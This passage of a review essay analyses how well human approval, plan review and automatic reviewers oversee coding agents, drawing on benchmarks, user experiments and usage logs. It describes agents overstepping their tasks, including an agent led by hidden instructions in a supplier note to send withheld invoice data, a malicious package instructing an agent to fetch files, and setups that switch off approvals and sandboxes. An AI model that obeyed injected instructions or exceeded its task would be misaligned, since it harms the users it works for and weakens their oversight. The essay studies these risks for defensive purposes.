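Plans from the agent's own model barely helped here. The benefit came from the stronger model's advice, which supports Microsoft's suggestion to plan with a capable model and implement with a cheaper one. A weaker planner could make results worse. When Qwen3-30B-Thinking wrote the plans for recorded runs on the full set of tasks, the share solved fell from 45.6% to 43.4%.

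The agent had already failed all 223 tasks, so a plan from its own model might help more on a fresh attempt. Such a plan might also help a person spot a wrong approach, which PAUSE doesn't test. The tasks also had fixed requirements, so the planner needed to understand the code but not the user.

None of these benchmarks measures what human review adds. To do that, researchers would have to give agents the same plans with and without a person reading the plans first, and use tasks where that person knows something the model can't find out.

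### Gaps made by deletion

When a benchmark removes details from a complete description, the missing requirements are ones that someone had already found important enough to mention and clear enough to express. Deleting them may also leave obvious holes in the text. Real requests often omit things because nobody thought of them, and the partner's nightly copy might not appear in even the most complete document.

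To check how realistic its requests were, *ClarEval* had two experts rate 50 of them for naturalness. The requests scored 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for real questions from Stack Overflow. This suggests the wording was believable, but it doesn't show that the missing details were as hard to notice as those in real requests. Stack Overflow questions are also usually written more carefully than instructions to an agent, because they are posted to strangers.

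*SWE-Clar* is more convincing in this respect because its requirements came from conversations between real clients and freelancers. Of the requirements that came up after the initial request, an average of 69% appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. But GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from those conversations, so a need that neither side mentioned could easily be missing from the benchmark too.

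The answer key can also make agents look worse than they are. Asking whether the product list should stay sorted while someone is paging through it is useful, but unless the designers removed that detail, the question counts as wasted and lowers the agent's precision. Low recall is stronger evidence of a weakness, because it means the agent missed details that the designers know the task needs.

### Users who always know the answer

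A simulated user replies to every question and has the correct answer. But the developer in the pagination example may never have heard of cursors, or may not remember the partner until something breaks. The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* also can't change its mind. Where a real client had changed a requirement, the designers used only the final version.

Simulated users make mistakes, but these are easier to correct than a person's because the replies can be reviewed, while a developer who clicks the wrong option gets no such review. In *SWE-Clar*, the checking model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies. About 300 of those were wrong, and review corrected most of them. In *AppWorld-UL*, a manual check of 312 simulated replies found only 4 errors.

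Evidence conflicts on how closely simulated users resemble real ones. *SWE-Together* (2026) showed four people pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated users with people in four countries on retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulation also understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

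These results are compatible, because a simulated transcript can look natural even if a real user would have behaved differently. Newer benchmarks try to copy users' behaviour as well as their wording. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) gave its simulated users personalities based on real coding sessions, although each still had a checked document with all the requirements. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) recorded where simulated users departed from real ones, for example by letting the agent continue when the real user had stepped in. Its ranking of agents was closer than two other rankings to one based on real users' sessions, with an agreement of 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the same order. A ranking from a benchmark with no user scored 0.53. Simulated users are therefore much better than none for deciding which agent is best, but this doesn't show that they accurately measure how much each question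 helps.

Using human participants doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) had computing students compare clarifying questions from a small trained model with those from its untrained version. They preferred the trained model's questions for precision and focus in 68% of cases. But the students were judging questions about someone else's invented request and didn't have to answer them during their own work.

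For commercial agents, the most important difference between simulated and real users is fatigue. GPT-5's simulated user in *Asking What Matters* answered a fifth question as carefully as the first, so extra questions had no drawback except a higher count. By the fifth question, a busy developer might just accept the recommended option, and the agent would treat that click as a real requirement. The scores after questioning therefore probably overstate what the same questions would achieve in a long working day.

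Real users can also volunteer information that the agent didn't ask for, which these tests don't allow. The *SWE-Clar* client had to keep its answers within the scope of each question, so an agent that asked only about page size would learn only the page size. A developer asked the same question might add that a partner copies the whole list every night.

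## Experiments on people who approve agent actions

Unlike a benchmark's simulated user, real people may not read and answer every question. Several teams ran experiments with people in 2025 and 2026. Most tested permission prompts, and very few tested plans.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic used the largest experiment to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage.

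The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
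| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A human reviewer would have added very little to auto mode. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%. If a tester had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the ones it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

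Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but other factors may have contributed. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the late cases may have included more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts.

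Fatigue can't explain most of the failures. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 800. On these figures, showing people fewer prompts would help, but most testers would still approve the dangerous command.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The figure is probably too low for developers at work. The testers weren't working on their own project, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, and someone in a test environment has some reason to approve a risky command and get on with the task. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. It's unclear how many of them write software for a living, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in a chart caption. But people would have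 to be about six and a half times as good as these testers to match auto mode, and working on their own project seems unlikely to make that much difference.

A bigger gap is that Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the share of harmless commands that the testers or auto mode refused in this study. A reviewer that refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. In Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' tool calls, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and at the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. So auto mode probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, but the experiment itself doesn't show that.

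The announcement also describes the study's method in only a few paragraphs, and it doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how many different ones there were. If there were only ten, auto mode's 937 blocks would be repeated decisions on the same ten cases, which is much weaker evidence than 1,053 separate tests.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in the post that announced its new default. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools on his blog, replied the next day. He accepted the main conclusion and wrote that "Confirmation fatigue is real", but he pointed out that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If an agent attempted five such commands over a long session, and each had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be about 44%, compared with near certainty if the testers were approving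 them.

Willison also asked for more independent confirmation of another claim in the same post, Anthropic's report that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. He described a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, and he wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against that. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

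The experiment didn't test plan approval or clarifying questions. People who miss a clearly dangerous command seem unlikely to notice a default of 50 products in an edit to `products.py`, but this is a guess based on a different task. Plans also give people more to judge than commands do, and interrupt them much less often.

### Approving more than the task required

An agent can exceed its task without doing anything obviously dangerous. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, it tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read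 the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

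| Who decided | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which referred 10 actions to the person | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The self-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked about 14 points less than the automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time either.

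The main reason is that people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Every attempt to read private information in this simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all those attempts without interfering with the tasks. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for private information too, presumably because they couldn't know what the assistant would later want to read.

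Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, people approved 133 at the prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The group approved 67% of the overreach prompts it saw, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action. The comparison is slightly unfair because "never" rules had already blocked some of the actions people would have refused. But even if each of those automatic blocks is counted as a refusal, the group let 60% of overreach through.

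Yan's data can't show why. People who have just written a set of rules may assume they are already protected and look less closely at what gets past the rules. People in all three groups reported similarly high control over the assistant, so those with the weakest protection didn't feel any less safe.

The 54% result understates the accuracy of the automated review, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the person and people then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Claude Code's auto mode blocks first and lets the user approve the action afterwards, which seems better if people tend to approve whatever they are shown.

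Some of these approvals were probably sound judgements, because Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the person was glad of it. People asked to approve every action clearly told the actions apart, as 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. The difference between the groups doesn't depend on the phone call. Without it, this group approved 32% of overreach, while the group with its own rules approved 61% of the overreach it saw.

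Other approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants said how the assistant should handle some sample actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" for a sample action and later saw a prompt for the matching overreach action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

The study took place in one session of about 11 minutes, with no coding tasks and no real money or data at stake. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the first, fully randomised sample gave a similar result.

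In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 14% of dangerous commands. The prompts may account for much of the difference. Yan's were in plain language and named the recipient or the amount of money, and 7 out of 18 deserved a refusal, so refusing was a normal part of the task. Anthropic's testers might approve 50 harmless prompts before they saw a dangerous one, which is closer to what developers experience at work.

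### What the prompt shows

If people approve bad actions because they can't see what is wrong with them, a more informative approval prompt should help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt doesn't show that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

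Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs and made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each design had 20 volunteers, so each percentage in the table is out of 120 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
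| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design, which the researchers proposed, adds one statement above the buttons. In the invoice example, the reviewer reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the original instruction.

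Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Rearranging them may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the last two designs differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

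Better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median times in the table, 50 prompts with a short description would take about 14 minutes, and 50 with the consequence statement about 28. Users are unlikely to accept that for routine commands. The consequence statement makes more sense for a few high-stakes actions, with software handling the others.

The software behind the consequence statement could also block actions without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues tried this with one agent, unsafe actions went through in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52, and the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs instead of 104. They suggest asking a person only when the software has too little evidence to decide.

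This kind of check relies on a restriction the user has stated, and the developer in the pagination example never mentioned old clients. A consequence statement such as "Requests without parameters will now return 50 products" might still help, because the developer could then object to something they hadn't thought to mention. But the experiment tested only consequences that broke an explicit instruction.

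### Checking during the task or at the end

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied the timing of approval. They interviewed eight people who had used existing agents on everyday tasks, and seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. One of them also said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

The researchers built a model that places a few checks where they should save the most time. It weighs the time a check takes against the chance that a step has gone wrong and the time needed to find the mistake and redo the work. For a shopping task, they assumed eight steps, each taking 20 seconds and having an 87.5% chance of being right. The chance of getting all eight right is then 0.875⁸, or about 34%.

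Suppose the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds, or 80 seconds less. If the mistake is in step 8, the check after step 4 saves no repeated work but still takes up the user's time.

Forty-eight people from a university then tried both approaches on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. A simulated agent made planned mistakes, based on failures that the researchers had seen in real agents. The results for preference and performance were different in strength:

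- **Preference:** 39 people (81%) preferred checks during the task, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference.
- **Performance:** checks during the task reduced the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%.

The time saved depended almost entirely on where the mistake was. People finished about 29% faster when it came early and about 2% faster when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made them about 4.5% slower. People strongly preferred the method with extra checks overall, but in some cases it was no better or slightly worse.

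Most participants also agreed that the extra checks reduced errors, but the study measured time, not how many errors they missed. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The experiment with people compared the researchers' method only with a single check at the end. Other schedules, such as checking every step, were compared in simulations.

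People also judged unreliably which tasks needed checking. Many considered the shopping task trivial and expected few checks, although it had the highest error rate per step. This is a problem for coding agents that let users decide when to plan, because users may skip planning for a task that sounds routine, such as adding pagination.

Early checks save the most time, which is a good argument for approving plans before any code exists. But the benefit depends on the reviewer noticing the mistake. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study could see a wrong item in a shopping cart, whereas a pagination plan with no mention of old clients doesn't look wrong.

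### Plan mode with and without better results

Only one of these experiments compared working with a plan mode to working without one, and it used spreadsheets. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for a spreadsheet agent at Microsoft. Twenty-four people did open-ended tasks with the plan mode and with a version of the agent that started work immediately.

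The plan mode first asked clarifying questions, then showed an editable plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. If someone left a question unanswered, the agent made an assumption and put it in the plan instead of asking again. This is a sensible way to handle skipped questions, because the agent's guess stays visible until the person approves the plan.

People refined the result less afterwards because they had given more of their requirements by answering questions at the start. They also rated the plan mode higher for collaboration and creative support. But the researchers found no notable differences between the finished workbooks. They concluded that the benefits came mainly from the questions and the interface.

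With 24 people, a modest improvement in the workbooks could easily have gone undetected. The tasks were open-ended, so there was no single correct workbook that a wrong assumption would have spoiled. A spreadsheet user can also see most of the result and fix it, while a developer can't see what the pagination change will do to a partner's nightly copy. The experiment is still a useful warning against taking satisfaction with plan mode as proof of better work. (Microsoft has since released the feature in Excel, so this was another company studying its own product.)

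### Planting an error in a plan

A direct test of plan approval would put a wrong assumption in a plan and count how many reviewers noticed. No published experiment appears to have done this with a coding agent. The closest is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), which gave 214 people plans and drafts that a model had produced for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so it contained the same error.

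The researchers tested whether a short exercise would make people review the plan more critically. One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted errors.

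People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the researchers conclude that this exercise reduced overreliance most effectively. The results only weakly support that conclusion, because this group did significantly better than people who considered changes to the plan, but not significantly better than people who just clicked "Proceed". In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group.

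Participants rated the combination of both exercises the most helpful, but it didn't make their feedback significantly more accurate than clicking "Proceed" did. An assumption exercise might still help in some cases. In separate interviews, one person used it to work out that the plan relied on information missing from the source material, and another noticed that the plan favoured one group's point of view. People could enter their own assumptions, but a model had written the choices, as it does for a coding agent's questions.

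These interviews also showed that people don't always read a plan shown on the screen. Only 4 of the 12 started with the plan, 5 went to the draft first, and the other 3 used the plan mainly for reference. In a coding agent's plan mode, there is no finished result to look at yet, so more people might read the plan, or they might approve it unread so that they can see some code.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checked whether an agent had completed a task correctly. Several trusted an answer because the agent's steps seemed logical or were the ones they would have taken themselves. People recognized wrong answers only 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a display that focused on the outcome. The study was small and didn't test the designs on an equal mix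 of tasks, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

Six of the 12 participants praised displays that listed the agent's assumptions, and two used those lists to find errors. Plans that state their assumptions may therefore help users find errors, but two people are far too few to show how often.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could tell developers about the partner's nightly copy, then give half of them a pagination plan with the line "Existing requests will receive the first page only" and the other half the same plan without it. They could then count how many developers object to the bad decision when it is written down and how many notice when it is missing. Probably far fewer would notice the omission.

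## What usage logs show about approving, rejecting and interrupting

Usage logs record what developers do with prompts and plans on their own projects, where a bad approval can have consequences for them. Anthropic has published the most figures, and OpenAI and Cursor have published a few. Two research teams have also studied logs that open-source developers made public. Together, these logs cover far more work than any experiment, but they rarely show why a developer made a particular choice.

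### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported a figure of 97% and added that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

Developers' refusals fell from 7 in 100 permission prompts to 3 in 100, but this doesn't show that developers became less careful. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts each figure is based on or what period it covers. Auto mode also arrived between the two reports, and people who switched to it stopped seeing most of these prompts, so the August figure may describe a different group of users. Newer models may also propose fewer bad commands.

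Anthropic interprets the high approval rates as a sign of fatigue. In August it wrote that a 97% rate suggests many users click through reflexively. Another engineering post, which repeats the 93% figure, says that users pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports that claim much more strongly than the approval rate does, because the testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

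### Why a careful reviewer also approves 97%

If 97% of prompts are harmless, a developer who reads every one closely will approve 97%. The rate barely changes if the developer stops looking for danger.

Suppose 5 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, and the developer also rejects 25 harmless ones because they are unnecessary or badly timed. A developer who catches none of the dangerous commands approves 97.5% of all commands. Catching all five lowers that rate by only half a percentage point, to 97.0%.

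Nobody has published what share of Claude Code's approval prompts are for dangerous commands, but it is probably small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls sampled from the company's public API appeared to be irreversible. The sample covers many kinds of agents, and Claude classified the calls.

OpenAI's automatic reviewer shows that high approval and careful checking can go together. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved during OpenAI's own use of Codex in March 2026. The reviewer also blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by weakening a security setting.

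Anthropic's accounts don't include how long each prompt stayed on screen, whether the user opened the script before approving it, or how many dangerous commands got through. Logs that recorded these would be more useful.

The 39% rejection rate for plans also needs careful interpretation. A plan makes many decisions at once, so it is more likely than a single command to contain something the user dislikes. Rejecting it also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't written any code yet and can revise the plan. The gap between 39% and 3% is good evidence that people don't approve everything by habit, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read plans compared with commands.

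A user who rejects a plan has engaged with it but may not have noticed a hidden assumption. For example, a developer might reject the pagination plan because it also rewrites the documentation, then approve a revision that still doesn't mention old clients.

The figure is also a percentage of plans, not tasks. If users eventually approved a plan for each of 100 tasks and rejected 39% of the plans they saw, they would have seen about 164 plans and rejected 64. Those rejections could come from 64 tasks with one each or from 32 tasks with two each. Users would have approved the first plan for 36 tasks in the first case and 68 in the second.

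### Prompts that users turned off

The approval rates cover only the prompts that users still received. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a Bash allow rule by hand, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much.

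It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of users with allow rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; in the second, about 24% of active users did. Either way, many users had greatly weakened their own protection, perhaps without realising what a Python rule permits.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure groups users who sensibly stopped a prompt for their project's test command with those who took the much bigger risk of turning off nearly every prompt. A clearer figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, where users had almost nothing to approve.

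These settings make the 97% approval rate slightly more concerning. Users tend to write allow rules for commands they approve repeatedly, which should leave a higher proportion of unusual commands among the remaining prompts, yet users still approved nearly all of those prompts.

Some Codex users have the same habit. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" who allowed every command beginning with `python`, but the researchers give no percentage. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another run of Codex with its approvals and sandbox turned off. These users worked at the company that makes the agent, so a lack of technical knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

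A sandbox can remove prompts without this risk. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode, but only 3 did with the automatic reviewer.

Cursor reported in February 2026 that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. It also wrote that approval fatigue gets worse when engineers switch between several agents. If fatigue is the main problem, users who see fewer prompts should look more closely at those that remain, but neither company shows whether they did.

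### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has compared what went wrong in manual and auto mode sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database rated 7 for severity.

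Harmful actions of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those working on riskier systems may have chosen manual approval more often, perhaps because they knew the risk. The grading also depended on a model, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with its grades.

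The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally harmful. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The pipeline might flag more auto mode sessions if, for instance, people used that mode for longer jobs. It might also flag fewer, in which case the real gap would be larger than the published one. Anthropic hasn't published the counts needed to tell which is true.

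It is also unclear whether the user saw a prompt for each harmful action in the manual sessions, because a broad allow rule could have allowed some to run without one. Still, the comparison is consistent with the experiment in which testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Together they make it likely that auto mode prevents more of this kind of harm than manual approval does in practice.

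Anthropic also found that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produced about 25% more pull requests. Again, people who produce a lot of code may have been quicker to adopt the mode, and a count of pull requests doesn't show whether the code did what users wanted.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* study from February 2026 describes how people's habits differ with experience. Anthropic looked at interactive Claude Code sessions by users who had signed up after 19 September 2025:

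- **Automatic approval:** users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.
- **Interruptions:** users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%.

Anthropic had not yet released auto mode to customers, so no automatic reviewer checked the actions in those sessions.

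Anthropic argues that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the rise in automatic approval and interruptions could have other causes. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users may have approved every action because they hadn't found the setting for automatic approval. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. And if automatic approval makes turns longer, users have more time to interrupt each one.

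The most experienced users are unusual, since reaching 750 sessions between September and February took an average of about five a day. Many people who disliked the product would have stopped before reaching that number, so the change with experience may partly reflect who kept using it.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* played down the same results, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but only from 5 to 9 in every 100 turns. In the other 91 turns, the user may have been watching and seen nothing wrong, or may not have been watching.

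People may also intervene less because the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Supervision of complex work is harder to explain this way. On Anthropic's public API, some human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving every step of a long task is impractical, but a complex task also gives the agent more decisions to make without telling anyone.

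### Why Claude stops and why users interrupt

Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons behind 500,000 human interruptions and the stops in 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% |
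| To ask what a vague or incomplete request meant | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for a password, token or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step on their own | 7% |
| To have an action confirmed first | 11% | Their requirements had changed since the task began | 5% |

About half of Claude's stops (35% plus 13%) could therefore reveal a decision that would otherwise stay hidden. A question about whether to use offsets or cursors belongs in the first row, and a question about what old clients should receive belongs in the third. A request for a password involves no decision about the product.

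But the table doesn't measure how often Claude asks when it should. The 13% is a share of stops, not of vague requests, so it leaves out any request that Claude didn't recognize as vague.

Users often interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In the users' column, missing context, corrections and changed requirements together account for 37% of interruptions. If experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, do so for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to redirect the work in only about 3 of every 100 turns (37% of 9%).

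The 32% for missing context and corrections is the closest of these figures to a measure of hidden assumptions that users caught by watching. However, it counts both a developer who remembers the partner's nightly copy and one who only tells Claude where the test files are in the same category.

### Two claims of "more than twice as often"

Anthropic makes two similarly worded comparisons that are easy to confuse. In the body of the study, it writes that Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In the list of main findings, which Kostov reposted on a professional forum in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, it writes that on the most complex tasks Claude asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

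Neither claim implies the other. For example, if Claude asked a question in 2% of turns on simple tasks and 5% on complex ones, and users interrupted 4% of the complex turns, the first claim would be true and the second false.

The first is more relevant to hidden assumptions, because it suggests that Claude has some sense of when a task leaves more to decide. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, may ask unnecessary questions, and may be affected by features such as plan mode. A model could ask twice as many questions on hard tasks and still ask about page size instead of old clients.

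### Who stops whom in public logs

Independent logs don't support the second claim. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with data up to September 2026, logged by a tool the developers had installed. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%.

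Baumann and colleagues were surprised that Claude's share was so much lower than in Anthropic's study. Some of the difference may come from what each team counted. Anthropic's count of stops includes requests for test results and credentials, while Baumann and colleagues give a call to AskUserQuestion as their example. If they counted only those calls, they would have missed questions in ordinary text. The studies also cover different periods and users. Still, the result from Baumann and colleagues is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's comparison as a general fact about Claude Code.

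Users objected far more often after a turn had finished than during it. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The rate was about the same when the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, so people who hand over nearly all the coding still judge the result.

But they judge what they can see. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of code from those sessions, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent wrote the code together. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a user can object to a broken button much more easily than to a weakness that doesn't show on screen.

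In these logs, the tool that Claude Code uses to submit a plan made up only 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often interrupt just as the agent moves from planning to coding. Some of these interruptions may be rejections at the approval prompt.

The log totals allow a rough check on Anthropic's 39% rejection rate for plans. The logs contain about 229,000 user prompts and 2,966 submitted plans, and users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. Applying that rate to every prompt gives about 1,500 interruptions straight after a plan, while applying it only to Claude Code's share of the data gives about 1,000. On these assumptions, users stopped the agent after a third to a half of its plans, so the 39% figure looks believable.

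The sample is limited to early adopters working in public, and about 16% of the sessions came from the logging tool's own repository. Sessions in which the developer gave up and committed nothing never reached the dataset, so some of the worst failures are missing. A model labelled the objections, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value.

### Misread requests that users noticed

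The logs in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* give a better idea of what users object to. The team used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected an agent or pushed back. The agent had misread the developer's intention in 27% of them. In 44% of those cases (about 12% of all episodes), the request had left an important gap.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scroll, where more items load as the user moves down the page, but the developer wanted separate pages to click through. The developer could see this mistake on the screen, but if a partner's program silently stopped after the first page, the conversation would contain no sign of the failure.

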